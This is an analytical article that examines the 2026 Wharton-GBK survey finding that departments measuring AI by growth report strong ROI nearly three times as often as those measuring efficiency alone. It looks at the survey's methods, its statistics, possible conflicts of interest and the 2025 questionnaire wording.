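# The 2026 Wharton-GBK finding that companies measuring AI by growth report stronger returns

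## The survey, its authors and what it means by return

In an October 2026 survey covering departments of large American companies, 35% of those that measure artificial intelligence (AI) by growth outcomes, such as added revenue or new customers, reported strong returns on it, compared with 13% of those that measure only efficiency.

The survey is the fourth in a yearly series by Wharton Human-AI Research, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School of business, and GBK Collective, a market research and consulting firm. Wharton's own page for the results, Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), is dated 13 October 2026 and titled "The Adaptive Advantage: Who's Winning With AI and How". The partners put out a press release the same day, Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), with the comparison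 between growth and efficiency as its headline. ROI is short for return on investment.

The series goes back to the launch of ChatGPT. Jeremy Korst, one of the three people who run the study, explained its origin in January on the Thriving on Overload podcast, in the episode *Jeremy Korst on the state of AI adoption, accountable acceleration* (2026). He and Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, had been discussing the headlines and predictions about AI, and decided to track what companies actually did. *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025), the third report, describes how the partnership grew. GBK led the first survey in 2023 alongside Puntoni, the joint study began in 2024, and by 2025 Wharton Human-AI Research was the sponsor while GBK did the research and analysis. For 2026 the partners mention only a collaboration, but the same arrangement probably continued,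 because in January Korst still described an annual programme that Wharton sponsors and GBK conducts.

The earlier surveys covered generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. The headline results for 2026 refer to AI in general, so respondents may also have had older tools in mind, such as software that flags suspicious payments, unless the questionnaire ruled them out.

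### The people and firms behind it

Two of the three people in charge are academics who co-direct Wharton Human-AI Research. Puntoni uses behavioural science to study how automation and algorithms affect consumers and society. Prasanna (Sonny) Tambe, a professor of operations, information and decisions, studies the economics of technical labour markets using very large datasets from online job platforms and career networks.

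Korst has held leadership jobs at Microsoft and T-Mobile, and he invests in and advises start-ups. He is also the founder and chief executive of Mindspan Labs, an AI consultancy and incubator. In the 2025 report he appears as a partner at GBK, but on Wharton's page for the 2026 report he has only the Mindspan title.

Both firms sell advice to companies. GBK Collective consults on pricing, product launches, sales effectiveness and new product development, and it runs surveys, focus groups and interviews for its clients. It also sells marketing mix modelling, a statistical method for estimating how much each kind of marketing adds to sales. Much of this work helps clients raise revenue or measure whether it has risen. A finding that companies do better when they measure AI by growth is therefore convenient for GBK, and it may also help Mindspan, an AI consultancy.

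The university and the market research firm also have people in common. Korst has a Wharton MBA and sits on one of the school's boards. The statistician Eric Bradlow is Vice Dean of AI and Analytics at Wharton, according to his profiles on the two partners' websites, GBK Collective's *Professor Eric Bradlow* and Wharton's *Eric T Bradlow*. The GBK profile adds that he co-founded the firm. Wharton Human-AI Research is part of the school's AI and analytics initiative, so a co-founder of the firm that does the analysis holds a senior post in the same area of the school that sponsors it.

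None of this is hidden, and there is no sign that it distorted the results. It matters in the choices that outsiders can't easily check, such as how to word a question, which answers to group together and which comparison to put in the headline. Korst has said openly that he and his two colleagues came to the work with "a generally positive perspective" on generative AI, while taking the concerns about it seriously. He also had a view on growth before the 2026 results came out. Discussing the 2025 survey with Chris Davis, managing editor of the trade publication *Business Travel News*, Korst said that in his experience it is much easier to "rally the troops" around new products, customers and markets than around the cost savings that chief executives describe to Wall Street. He may well be right, but the 2026 headline agrees with what he already believed.

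### Who answered

The 2026 survey had 1,416 respondents from large companies in the United States. Business Wire divides them into leaders (managers, directors, vice presidents and top executives) and employees (entry-level and mid-level staff). The study included employees for the first time in 2026.

The survey counts everyone from manager up as a "leader", so a leader could be someone who runs a small team and has never seen the company's AI budget. Middle managers are therefore leaders too, not "mid-level employees".

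Wharton's introduction to the report and the key findings in the press release both omit the dates of the fieldwork, the minimum company size, the method of recruitment, and the number of leaders among the 1,416 respondents. The previous year's rules can't reliably fill these gaps. That survey took only senior decision-makers at companies with at least 1,000 employees and more than $50 million in revenue. The new survey included entry-level staff, so at least one of those rules has changed, and the others may have changed too.

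The most important gap is probably the recruitment method. People who agree to answer a questionnaire about AI at work may be keener on AI than colleagues who ignore the invitation, and a larger sample would not correct this bias. The survey dates also matter because AI tools change within months, so opinions given early in the year and in late summer could be about different products.

The precision of the results on returns depends on how many leaders responded. In the survey as a whole, 80% of leaders report positive returns and 28% report strongly positive ones. If the respondents included a random sample of 1,000 leaders, chance alone could move that 28% by about three percentage points in either direction. With 300 leaders, it could move by about five points. Figures for smaller groups of leaders, such as those whose departments measure only efficiency, are less precise.

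### Calculated returns and reported returns

Return on investment has a standard definition. It is the gain from an investment minus its cost, divided by its cost:

$$\text{ROI} = \frac{\text{gain} - \text{cost}}{\text{cost}}$$

A department that spends 100,000 dollars on AI and gains 130,000 dollars from it has an ROI of 30,000 divided by 100,000, or 30%.

The main difficulty in calculating ROI is deciding what counts as a gain. Suppose the 130,000 dollars stands for 2,600 hours of staff time that the AI saved, at 50 dollars an hour. If the department fills those hours with work that customers pay for, or if its wage bill falls by the same amount, the gain appears in the company's accounts and the ROI is 30%. If staff hours, pay and sales all stay the same, the accounts show only the 100,000 dollar cost, and the ROI is minus 100%.

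Costs are also hard to measure, because companies have to decide whether to include training and the weeks staff spent on failed trials. Strictly speaking, a gain is an improvement over what would have happened without the AI, which company accounts don't record. If sales rose by 5% in a year when the whole market rose by 5%, the AI may have added nothing.

The survey asked respondents for their opinion of their returns, not for a calculated figure. "Strong ROI" means that a respondent described the returns as "strongly positive", the top answer on offer. That answer has no set percentage. One manager might choose it for a return of 20%, another might keep it for an investment that had paid for itself twice over, and a third might rely on a general impression without ever having calculated the return. A department with a calculated ROI of 15% could land in a higher category than one with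 40% if its head was more optimistic.

Korst and his colleagues deliberately asked for opinions, at least when they first included the ROI question in 2025. He told Davis that they asked broadly about perceptions, whereas researchers at MIT and the consulting firm McKinsey had been looking for "actual, tangible financial ROI". He reasoned that measurable returns may be hard to find at scale so early on, and that the people giving their perceptions also set budgets and decide what to deploy. On Thriving on Overload he added that the team would very much like to have hard measures as well. The returns in the 2026 results are also ones that leaders "report".

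The survey is a sensible way to learn what companies will do next, because a vice president who believes that AI is paying off will ask for more money for it, whatever the accountants find. It is much weaker evidence that one department earns more from AI than another, though a hurried reader will take a headline about strong ROI that way. The 35% and 13% figures are the shares of people in two kinds of department who are very pleased with their returns.

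### Growth outcomes and efficiency measures

Growth outcomes are results that make the business larger, such as more revenue, more customers or new products. Efficiency measures track whether the existing business does its work with fewer resources, for instance through hours saved, lower costs or more output per worker. Suppose a customer service team uses AI to draft its replies. Its manager could measure efficiency by counting the minutes spent on each enquiry, and growth by counting how many of those customers buy again. The minutes could fall without any change in repeat purchases.

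Korst and Puntoni gave profitability, throughput and workforce productivity as examples of what companies were tracking in 2025. Throughput, the amount of work that gets through a process in a given time, is a measure of efficiency, and so is productivity. Profitability could count as either growth or efficiency, because profit rises when a company sells more and also when it spends less. The headline figures for 2026 come without a list of which measures counted as growth, so it isn't clear how a department that tracks profit would be classified. If many departments track profit, moving them from one group to the other could change both percentages.

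Departments in the 13% group measure efficiency alone. Departments in the 35% group measure growth, but the headline figures don't show whether they also measure efficiency. Many probably do, since hours saved are usually the easiest thing to count. The comparison may therefore be partly between departments that track several kinds of result and departments that track one, rather than purely between growth and efficiency.

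### A snapshot of different people

The survey is cross-sectional, meaning it questions a set of people once each, at roughly the same time. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, used that term for the 2025 edition. The report itself used "repeated cross-sectional", which means the survey is repeated every year without trying to reach the same people again. In a panel study, researchers would return to the same companies each year and could see what each one changed and what happened afterwards.

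The 2026 edition almost certainly surveyed a new sample of leaders instead of following the same ones from 2025. Wharton calls it a "year-over-year study", but the 2025 report used that phrase right next to "repeated cross-sectional". If the share of leaders with strong returns rises from one year to the next, returns may have improved, or the second year's respondents may simply work for different companies in different industries. The 2026 total is larger than the roughly 800 respondents in 2025, but it includes employees, so the number of leaders may not have grown.

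A survey taken at one point in time also can't show whether the measuring or the returns came first. A department that measures AI by revenue and rates its returns as strongly positive may have begun to track revenue in 2024, dropped the projects that brought none in, and done well as a result. Or it may have begun to track revenue because one AI project happened to bring in a lot of money that year. Either way, it would give the same two answers in 2026. According to the press release, stronger returns "depend on how companies measure value", but that wording fits only the first case.

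## The main result: 35% against 13%

The headline and key findings on Business Wire compare "companies" that measure AI against growth outcomes with those that focus on efficiency alone, but the partners use "departments" in the caption to the picture of the report's cover. The key findings and the caption give the same two percentages, so both describe the same comparison. "Departments" is probably the right word, since people tend to simplify when they write headlines.

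### Companies, departments and people

It matters whether the survey compares companies or departments. Suppose an insurer's marketing department counts the new policies AI brings in, while its claims department counts the hours AI saves. If the survey compares departments, this insurer has one in each group, and the result may partly reflect the difference between marketing and claims handling. If it compares companies, somebody had to decide which group the whole insurer belongs to. Only a comparison of companies would fit the headline's suggestion that some firms approach AI better than others.

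The respondents were individuals, so two managers at the same insurer could have landed in different groups. It is also unclear whether they were rating the returns of their department or their whole company. In 2025 Korst and Puntoni asked about the return on the whole organisation's generative AI. If the team kept that question in 2026 but asked about measurement department by department, the 35% is the share of people in departments that measure AI by growth who think their company is getting very good returns from AI. A marketing director could then give the top answer because AI saved money in the claims department.

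The release's key findings and the introduction on Knowledge at Wharton also omit the question wording, the answer options and the number of respondents in each group. Wharton offers the full report as a separate download, and the group sizes are the first thing to look for in it.

Without the survey question's wording, "efficiency alone" could mean two things. Respondents may have ticked every measure their department uses, so one growth measure among five efficiency measures might put a department in the growth group. Or they may have named the department's main focus, so some departments in the efficiency group could also track revenue. The word "alone" fits the first reading better, but the partners also write "focused on", which fits the second.

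### What "nearly three times" means

The share of departments reporting strong returns is about 2.7 times as high among those that measure growth (35% against 13%). Both percentages are rounded, so the true ratio in the sample could be anywhere between about 2.6 and 2.8, and "nearly three times" is fair. The difference is 22 percentage points.

A statistician might also calculate the odds ratio. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't:

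$$\frac{35/65}{13/87} = \frac{0.54}{0.15} \approx 3.6$$

The odds ratio is 3.6 whether the groups are compared on strong returns or on the lack of them, but the simple ratio changes. The shares of departments that did not report strong returns are 65% and 87%, so the efficiency-only group is only about 1.3 times as likely to fall short. However, readers often mistake the odds ratio for the simple ratio and conclude that strong returns are 3.6 times as common. The 22-point gap is the hardest of these figures to misread.

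All of these figures are based on counts of departments, so they don't measure the size of the returns. Suppose every department with strong returns earns 30% on its AI spending and every other department earns 10%. The growth group then averages 17% and the efficiency-only group 12.6%, a ratio of about 1.3, although strong returns are 2.7 times as common in the growth group. Now suppose the few strong performers in the efficiency-only group earn 100%, perhaps because they automated something very expensive. That group's average rises to 21.7%, above the growth group's 17%, while the survey percentages stay the same.

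Most departments that measure growth (65%) did not report strong returns either. A manager who starts counting new customers because of this survey could well be among them.

The two groups also overlap a good deal. We can estimate the overlap by assuming that each respondent has a private score for their returns from AI, that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and that everyone above a certain score ticks "strongly positive". The average scores must then be about three-quarters of a standard deviation (the usual measure of a curve's width) apart to put 35% of one group and 13% of the other above that score, which is a sizeable difference by the standards of opinion surveys. If we picked one respondent at random from each group, the one from the growth group would have the higher score about 70% of the time, and the one from the efficiency-only group about 30%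 of the time.

### How the two groups fit with the overall figures

Of all leaders, 80% report positive returns, including 28% who report strongly positive ones. That leaves 52% whose returns are positive but not strong, and 20% who don't report a positive return. Among leaders with positive returns, 35% call them strong (28% out of 80%). This matches the 35% in the headline by coincidence and is unrelated to how companies measure AI.

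The growth group's 35% is 7 points above the 28% for all leaders, while the efficiency-only group's 13% is 15 points below it. The headline nevertheless emphasizes the growth group. An equally accurate headline, "Departments that measure only efficiency are half as likely as average to report strong returns", would have directed readers to the group that differs more from the average.

The 28% also gives a clue to the size of the groups. Suppose that every leader belongs to one group or the other, and call the growth group's share of leaders $p$. The overall figure has to be the weighted average of the two:

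$$35p + 13(1 - p) = 28$$

This gives $p = 15/22$, or about 68%, though rounding could put it anywhere between 64% and 73%. On that assumption, most large American companies or departments already measure growth, and about a third measure only efficiency.

The assumption may well be false. Some departments don't measure their returns from AI at all, some may track only error rates or other measures of quality, and some respondents won't know what their department tracks. In 2025 Korst and Puntoni asked 748 of their 801 respondents about specific measures, leaving out about 7%. If the 2026 survey also has a third group, the share of that group reporting strong returns depends on the group's size. The table uses invented group sizes, and its last column shows the share that would keep the overall result at 28%.

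| Growth group | Efficiency-only group | Everyone else | Strong returns among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 32% | none | not applicable |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 29% |

In the last row, respondents outside both groups are more than twice as likely to report strong returns as those whose departments measure efficiency. If many of the respondents outside both groups measure nothing, that would be an odd result and should be reported as a separate finding. The growth group can't include more than about 80% of leaders, because 35% of a larger group would exceed the 28% of all leaders who report strong returns.

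The calculation would also change if the overall and group percentages were based on different sets of leaders. The 2025 survey let people answer that it was too early to tell what the return was. Suppose 10% of leaders gave that answer in 2026, and the team included them in the overall 28% but not in the comparison of the two groups. Among the remaining leaders, 31% would have strong returns, and the growth group would have to make up 82% of them instead of 68%. The calculation would also be invalid if the 35% and 13% include employees, because the 28% covers only leaders.

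The key findings don't give the share of each group that reports *any* positive return. If that share were 80% in both groups, 45% of the growth group and 67% of the efficiency-only group would have chosen a milder positive answer, and the groups would differ only in how enthusiastic they are about their returns. The difference would be more serious if far more people in the efficiency-only group saw no return.

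### What chance can explain

Any two groups of people will differ a little by luck. The usual way to allow for this is a 95% margin of error, which for a gap between two percentages is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, here 0.35 and 0.13, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in the groups. If researchers repeated a survey many times with fresh random samples, the range from the measured gap minus this margin to the measured gap plus it would contain the true gap about 95% of the time.

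The calculation needs group sizes, so the table below assumes two pairs of them. The larger pair roughly matches the two-thirds share worked out above, and the smaller is deliberately pessimistic.

| Assumed sizes (growth, efficiency only) | Margin on the gap | Range for the gap | Range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 200 | about 7 points | 15 to 29 points | 1.8 to 3.9 |
| 100 and 50 | about 13 points | 9 to 35 points | 1.3 to 5.8 |

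The gap stays well above zero in both cases. If the two groups were the same, random samples of 400 and 200 people would produce a gap this large less than once in a million surveys. With samples of 100 and 50, it would happen roughly once in 200. The margin of error would reach the full 22 points only if the groups had about 36 and 18 people, which seems unlikely in a survey of 1,416. For comparison, the industry groups in the 2025 survey had 107 to 197 people each.

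The "nearly three times" ratio is much less certain. In the smaller case, 13% of the efficiency-only group is six or seven people, so the ratio would change noticeably if a couple of them had answered differently. The data would be compatible with a true ratio of 1.5 or of 5.

These margins are also valid only if the partners made one comparison and reported it, and they almost certainly made many. In 2025 Korst and Puntoni broke down their answers by type of department, industry, company size and seniority, and marked the differences that passed a test at the 95% level. About one comparison in 20 passes that test by luck when there is no real difference. If the 2026 team made 100 unrelated comparisons between groups of 100 and 50 people, and there were no real differences, the chance that at least one would show a gap as unlikely as this one would be about one in three. With groups of 400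 and 200, the chance would still be negligible. The group sizes therefore matter more than the margins alone suggest, but the key findings leave them out.

The formula also assumes random samples. If the partners weighted the answers, or if several respondents came from the same company, the real margins would be wider. Even if they were 50% wider, the gap would still be above zero in both cases, though only just in the smaller one. Margins of error also don't account for bias from a recruitment method that attracts AI enthusiasts, or from a question that people in different departments understand differently.

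Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, unless the groups were very small or Wharton and GBK picked this result out of a great many. But chance could easily account for a good part of the gap's size.

### Growth, or simply more measures

The growth group may well measure efficiency too, so the two groups could differ in how many things they track as well as in whether they track growth. In the 2025 survey, Korst and Puntoni let respondents tick any number of nine ways to measure returns, and respondents ticked 3.6 on average. None of the nine was revenue, customers or new products, so the team must have changed the list for 2026 or counted something broader, such as profit, as growth. But if respondents again ticked three or four measures each, very few would have ticked only growth outcomes.

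People who tick more boxes are more likely to tick a growth outcome, so the growth group would measure more even if nobody had a strategy and everyone ticked at random. In a made-up example, a list has nine measures, three for growth and six for efficiency, and each person has a 40% chance of ticking each one, which gives the 2025 average of 3.6. About 78% of people tick at least one growth outcome and so join the growth group, and 95% of that group also tick at least one efficiency measure. The growth group averages 3.9 ticks and the efficiency-only group 2.5.

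A department that tracks four things may know more about its AI projects than one that tracks two, or it may just have more chances to find a number it likes. Either could make the top answer more common without any special role for growth. (Whether measuring anything *causes* better returns is a separate question.)

The published percentages aren't enough to determine whether the difference comes from measuring growth or from measuring both growth and efficiency. Suppose that, of 400 departments that measure growth, 360 also measure efficiency and 40 measure growth alone. If measuring growth makes the difference, 35% of each group might report strong returns. If measuring both makes the difference, the share might be about 37% among the 360 and only 13% among the 40, the same as among departments that measure efficiency alone. The overall rate for the 400 is about 35% in both cases.

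A better test would hold the number of measures constant by comparing departments that track two efficiency measures, such as hours saved and cost per enquiry, with departments that track one efficiency measure and one growth outcome. If the 2026 questionnaire let people tick several answers, Korst and his colleagues already have the data for it.

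## Chief AI officers, approved platforms, agents and employees' views

Wharton and GBK also compared companies by who oversees AI and by whether they have settled on a single tool. The gaps in both comparisons are wider than the gap for measuring growth. According to the key findings on Business Wire, companies with a chief AI officer, an executive whose job is to oversee the company's use of AI, do better than companies that gave this task to an existing executive (58% against 24%). Companies with one approved AI platform, presumably a product they have vetted for their staff, do better than those still experimenting (50% against 9%).

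| Comparison | Higher share | Lower share | Gap | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures growth, or efficiency alone | 35% | 13% | 22 points | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Designated chief AI officer, or existing executive | 58% | 24% | 34 points | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| One approved platform, or still experimenting | 50% | 9% | 41 points | 5.6 | 10 |

The platform gap is the widest however we calculate it. The gap for chief AI officers is wider than the growth gap in percentage points and in odds, but smaller as a simple ratio because it starts from 24%, while the growth gap starts from 13%.

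"More than five times" would have been a more dramatic headline than "nearly three times". The partners may not have used it because the finding is almost obvious, since a company that is still experimenting has had little time to earn a strong return.

### Whether "stronger" means "strongly positive"

Wharton and GBK write "strong ROI" when comparing growth with efficiency, but "stronger ROI" in their comparisons involving chief AI officers and approved platforms. "Stronger ROI" may or may not refer to the top answer, "strongly positive".

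The 58% and 24% figures almost certainly don't count every leader who reports a positive return. Of all leaders, 80% report one, so both figures would be well below average, and companies where nobody in particular oversees AI would have to do best of all. The figures more likely count only leaders who chose the top answer, but that is hard to reconcile with earlier data. Only 28% of leaders chose that answer, so even if all of them worked for companies with a designated chief AI officer, such companies could account for no more than 48% of leaders (28 divided by 58). Yet in 2025 Korst and Puntoni found chief AI officers in 60% of companies, and 58% of 60% is 35%, which exceeds the 28% who chose the top answer.

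A stricter definition in 2026 could explain this. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *GenAI in the Enterprise*, a summary of a webinar on the 2025 results, counts companies with a chief AI officer "or equivalent", which could include existing executives who took on the job. The 2026 survey separates them. If every leader's company belongs to one of the two groups, designated officers are rare:

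$$58p + 24(1 - p) = 28$$

This gives $p = 4/34$, or about 12% of leaders. Other researchers find more chief AI officers, though they again use a looser definition. JD Supra's *The State of AI*, which discusses a 2026 leadership survey, reports that 38.5% of organisations have a chief AI officer or equivalent, up from 33.1% a year earlier.

The percentages may also run the other way, so that 58% is the share of leaders *with strong returns* whose companies have a chief AI officer. The remaining 18% (after 58% and 24%) could then be leaders at companies where nobody has the job, and the 41% left over from the platform figures could be those at companies with several platforms. On this reading, the officers might make no difference, because if 60% of all companies still had one, as in 2025, we'd expect about the same share among the successful ones. The partners' wording makes the ordinary reading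 more likely, but a company should check the full report before it hires anyone because of this result.

### What an officer or a platform might do

A chief AI officer could plausibly raise returns by settling who makes decisions about AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders in several countries, and 37% said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*). Korst argued in the webinar that these officers succeed when they connect technology with the business and don't treat AI as a separate technical field.

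Many chief AI officers have less power than their title suggests. Between April and June, IBM (2026) surveyed 1,667 chief AI officers and others in similar jobs around the world. Only 18% said they had full control over AI investment decisions, and 29% said their organisations quickly adjust decisions and resources when results show room for improvement. If the Wharton-GBK gap were mainly due to officers moving money from failing projects to successful ones, we'd expect more of them to control the money.

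IBM also describes a "high-impact" group of officers, who say that 63% of their AI projects deliver measurable business outcomes, compared with 43% among the rest. In this group, 96% cut back projects that fail to deliver, even when a senior colleague sponsors them, compared with 46% of the others. Officers could plausibly help companies in this way. But IBM describes the group as one whose organisations report stronger results, so the difference in project success may partly reflect how IBM chose its members. Everyone surveyed also runs AI as their job, so the survey can't show how companies fare without an AI officer.

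A single platform could save money more directly, since the company negotiates one contract, connects one system to its data and teaches everybody the same tool. But companies often approve a platform after a trial has gone well, in which case the approval is partly a result of good returns.

### Why wide use can bring modest returns

Two-thirds of respondents (67%) report using AI agents, which carry out tasks or run workflows instead of only answering questions. Far fewer say that AI is fully embedded in core processes (28%) or that they let agents act autonomously (17%). If everyone who allows autonomy also uses agents, about a quarter of agent users allow it. The share with fully embedded AI equals the share of leaders with strongly positive returns, but the two groups could overlap completely, partly or not at all.

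A company can truthfully say it uses AI even when most of its staff do not. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative survey of American workers to measure generative AI use by occupation and task. It calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half do.

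An invented example shows what shallow use does to ROI. A department of 100 people costs 10 million dollars a year. Forty of them use AI for a quarter of their work, and they finish that work in 20% less time. The department saves

$$0.40 \times 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.02$$

or 2% of its time, worth 200,000 dollars. Suppose licences, training and support cost 150,000 dollars. The ROI is 33% if staff put every saved hour to good use, and minus 33% if they put only half of the hours to good use. Now suppose 80 people use AI for half of their work. The saving rises to 8% of the department's time, or 800,000 dollars. Even if the costs double and staff waste half of the saved hours, the ROI is 33%.

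Savings at one step of a process can also have little effect on the final result. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Producing More Software. Why Isn't It Being Used?* (2026), AI greatly speeds up software development, but human bottlenecks keep many of the gains from reaching customers. Suppose a new version of a program takes nine weeks, including three for writing code. If AI halves the coding time but reviews, tests and approvals take as long as before, customers get the program only 17% sooner. The programmers' manager would see a much larger gain in efficiency than the sales director would.

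Limits on agents create bottlenecks of this kind, because a person has to approve what the agent does. HFS Research's *Market Impact Report* says that 22% of organisations are comfortable letting agents run a whole domain or act with broad autonomy, which is close to the Wharton-GBK figure. HFS attributes this to unresolved questions about accountability, explainability and regulation, rather than to the technology. In the IBM survey, 48% of AI heads say that agents start and carry out actions across workflows, but 75% say that governance, risk or compliance delays such action. Some of that delay is probably worthwhile, because mistakes by unsupervised agents, such as sending the wrong refund to a thousand customers, would also lower ROI.

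Companies may also be failing to record some of their returns. HFS Research found that 67% still rely on productivity metrics from earlier waves of automation, which it says makes the value of agents hard to prove. If an agent answers sales enquiries overnight and wins new customers, a department that counts only staff hours will record almost no benefit. Departments that measure efficiency alone could therefore be reporting low returns partly because they overlook gains, though the survey can't show how much this lowers their figure.

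### Leaders see more change than employees do

Leaders are more likely than employees to say that workflows have changed significantly (73% versus 58%) and that employees get enough AI training (78% versus 56%).

The leaders may be right about workflows. Unless the partners matched leaders with their own staff, the two groups mostly work for different companies, and a director's work may have changed more than a clerk's. On training I would trust the employees more, because they know whether they can use the tools, and other evidence supports them. Hale (2026), in *Many businesses are deploying AI faster than they’re preparing employees*, describes leaders who feel prepared for AI and employees who feel they lack education and guidance. PwC (2026), in *Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind*, warns that access to learning is falling even as AI use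 speeds up.

The ROI figures come only from leaders, who gave more positive answers than employees to both questions. On training, 78% of leaders think it adequate, while 56% of employees are satisfied with it. If the share reporting positive returns fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 80% to 57%. This calculation illustrates how much the result could depend on who answers. It doesn't estimate the true figure, because most employees never see what AI costs or earns and would be poor judges of its returns.

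Optimism distorts the comparison between growth and efficiency less. If leaders in both groups overstate returns equally, both percentages are too high but a gap remains. The gap could be misleading, though, if one group has more senior respondents. In 2025, Korst and Puntoni found that 81% of vice presidents and above saw positive returns, against 69% of middle managers. The senior group was also twice as likely to say their company was adopting generative AI much faster than others (56% against 28%), and it is hard to see how more than half of large companies could be much faster than the rest.

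If vice presidents and above made up 60% of the growth group and 40% of the efficiency-only group, a 12-point difference between ranks would create a gap of only 2.4 points between the groups, which is small compared with the 22-point gap. The difference between ranks could be larger for the top answer, though, so a breakdown of the 2026 result by seniority would be useful.

### Entry-level jobs and fading skills

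Twenty-four percent of respondents expect their companies to hire fewer entry-level staff, and 14% expect fewer executive hires, while 82% say AI helps newer employees contribute faster. These answers are compatible. If, for example, newcomers work at half speed while they learn the job, and AI cuts that period from six months to four, each does ten months' worth of full-speed work in the first year instead of nine. A department that used to hire ten people could then hire nine and get the same work done, or hire ten and do more. The choice depends largely on whether it has more work to do, so a company that is winning customers has less reason to hire fewer people.

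The key findings omit the share of respondents who expect more entry-level hiring, which could be larger than the 24% who expect less. In 2025, 17% of leaders expected their departments to hire fewer interns, but 49% expected them to hire more. Interns and entry-level staff aren't the same group, so the rise from 17% to 24% isn't evidence of a trend.

Among managers and directors, 32% worry that their own skills or cognition are declining with AI, compared with 48% of vice presidents and above and 46% of employees. One possible reason is that managers and directors spend more of their day on meetings and staff problems, which they can't easily hand to AI, but the survey results don't test this.

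The senior group was the most positive about returns in 2025, but in 2026 its members are at least as worried as anyone about what AI is doing to their own abilities, which suggests they are not simply enthusiasts. If the worry is justified, some of the harm from AI will appear years after the savings, when a company needs people who can do the work or check it without help. A leader who rates this year's returns as strongly positive has probably not accounted for that harm.

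## How the 2025 survey asked about returns

Many of the open questions about the 2026 result concern the survey's wording, which the published highlights omit. The 2025 survey's wording is easier to check because Korst and Puntoni printed the questions in their full report.

The 2023 and 2024 surveys did not ask about ROI. They mainly tracked how many business leaders used generative AI and what they used it for. The share using it at work at least once a week rose from 37% of 672 respondents in 2023 to 72% of 802 in 2024, and then to 82% in 2025. The team reworded the usage question in 2024 and added people from finance and legal departments, so the 2023 and 2024 figures aren't perfectly comparable, but the new wording alone is unlikely to have nearly doubled the share.

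### Who answered in 2025

The third survey was a 15-minute online questionnaire, open from 26 June to 11 July 2025. Its 801 respondents were all senior decision-makers at American companies with at least 1,000 employees and more than $50 million in revenue. Wharton published the results on 28 October (Knowledge at Wharton, *2025 Report*, 2025).

The "senior" respondents were 429 managers and directors and 372 vice presidents, top executives, owners and founders. The second group made up 46% of the sample, far more than its share of the managers in a typical company. This matters because the two groups gave quite different answers about returns.

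### The question about returns

Korst and Puntoni asked what the return on the organisation's generative AI initiatives had been to date, "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership". Respondents who knew the figures could use them, but a marketing director who had never seen a figure could also answer honestly after hearing the chief executive praise the AI programme at a meeting.

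The top answer on the questionnaire was "significantly positive", defined as "clear financial returns or major operational improvements". A company could therefore choose it without having made any money from AI. For example, an insurer that used AI to settle claims in six days instead of ten could correctly answer "significantly positive" even if the only change in its accounts was the money spent on the AI. If every respondent followed this wording, the share who chose the top answer is an upper limit on the share with clear financial returns.

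How to interpret the 2026 comparison between growth and efficiency depends on whether the team kept the same wording. If they did, a department that measures only efficiency could give the top answer because of a large efficiency gain, and it is surprising that only 13% of such departments did. If they asked only about financial returns, part of the gap could come from the definition, since saved hours often don't show up in a company's accounts.

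### What respondents said

Overall, 74% of respondents reported a positive return, with 35% calling it significantly positive and 39% giving a milder positive answer. Another 9% were neutral, 3% reported a negative return, and 12% said it was too early to tell or that their projects were still pilots.

| Group | Significantly positive | Any positive return | Too early to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 35% | 74% | 12% |
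| Vice presidents and above | 45% | 81% | 8% |
| Managers and directors | 27% | 69% | 16% |
| Revenue of $50 million to $250 million | 41% | 76% | 9% |
| Revenue of $250 million to $2 billion | 36% | 80% | 10% |
| Revenue of $2 billion or more | 26% | 57% | 25% |
| Technology and telecoms | 49% | 88% | 8% |
| Banking and finance | 43% | 83% | 5% |
| Professional services | 37% | 83% | 8% |
| Manufacturing | 32% | 75% | 12% |
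| Retail | 25% | 54% | 19% |
| Other industries | 30% | 68% | 16% |

The question was about the whole organisation, so a vice president and a manager at the same company should have been rating the same thing. Yet the senior group was 18 percentage points more likely than managers and directors to give the top answer. Managers and directors were more often undecided, but that explains little of the difference, because among people who gave a verdict, about 49% of the senior group chose the top answer, compared with 33% of managers and directors.

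Korst and Puntoni call the managers "more realistic" because managers see the daily effects of AI. They may be right, but vice presidents are more likely to see the budget, and the survey has no independent measure of returns to check either group's answers against. The earlier estimate of how much seniority could distort the 2026 comparison used the 12-point difference in positive returns. Using the 18-point difference in top answers instead raises the possible distortion from 2.4 points to 3.6, which is still small compared with the 22-point gap.

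Undecided answers have more effect on the comparison by company size. A quarter of respondents at the largest companies said it was too early to tell, compared with 9% at the smallest. Leaving these people out shrinks the gap in top answers between the smallest and largest companies from 15 points to 9. Korst and Puntoni's explanation is that big companies may take longer to get AI working in all their systems.

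The gap between technology companies and retailers is 24 points, slightly more than the 2026 gap between departments that measure growth and those that measure only efficiency. Korst and Puntoni suggest that returns come sooner where the work is already digital than where a company has to move physical goods. A software company, for example, can add an AI tool to its product within weeks.

### The nine ways of measuring returns

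A separate question asked to what extent organisations measured the ROI of generative AI, and 72% of respondents said theirs measured it formally. So the 748 people who saw the list of nine measures included many whose organisations measured returns only informally.

| Measure on the 2025 list | Share choosing it | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Employee engagement or productivity, such as clicks or hours used | 47% | Activity and staff |
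| Profit or loss specific to generative AI | 46% | Money |
| Employee performance after training | 42% | Staff |
| Effects of consultants' recommendations | 42% | Strategy or operations |
| Throughput and efficiency gains | 42% | Efficiency |
| Time until new hires become productive | 37% | Staff |
| Spending linked to business targets | 36% | Depends on the target |
| Retention of new employees | 35% | Staff |
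| AI use compared with similar companies | 33% | Activity |

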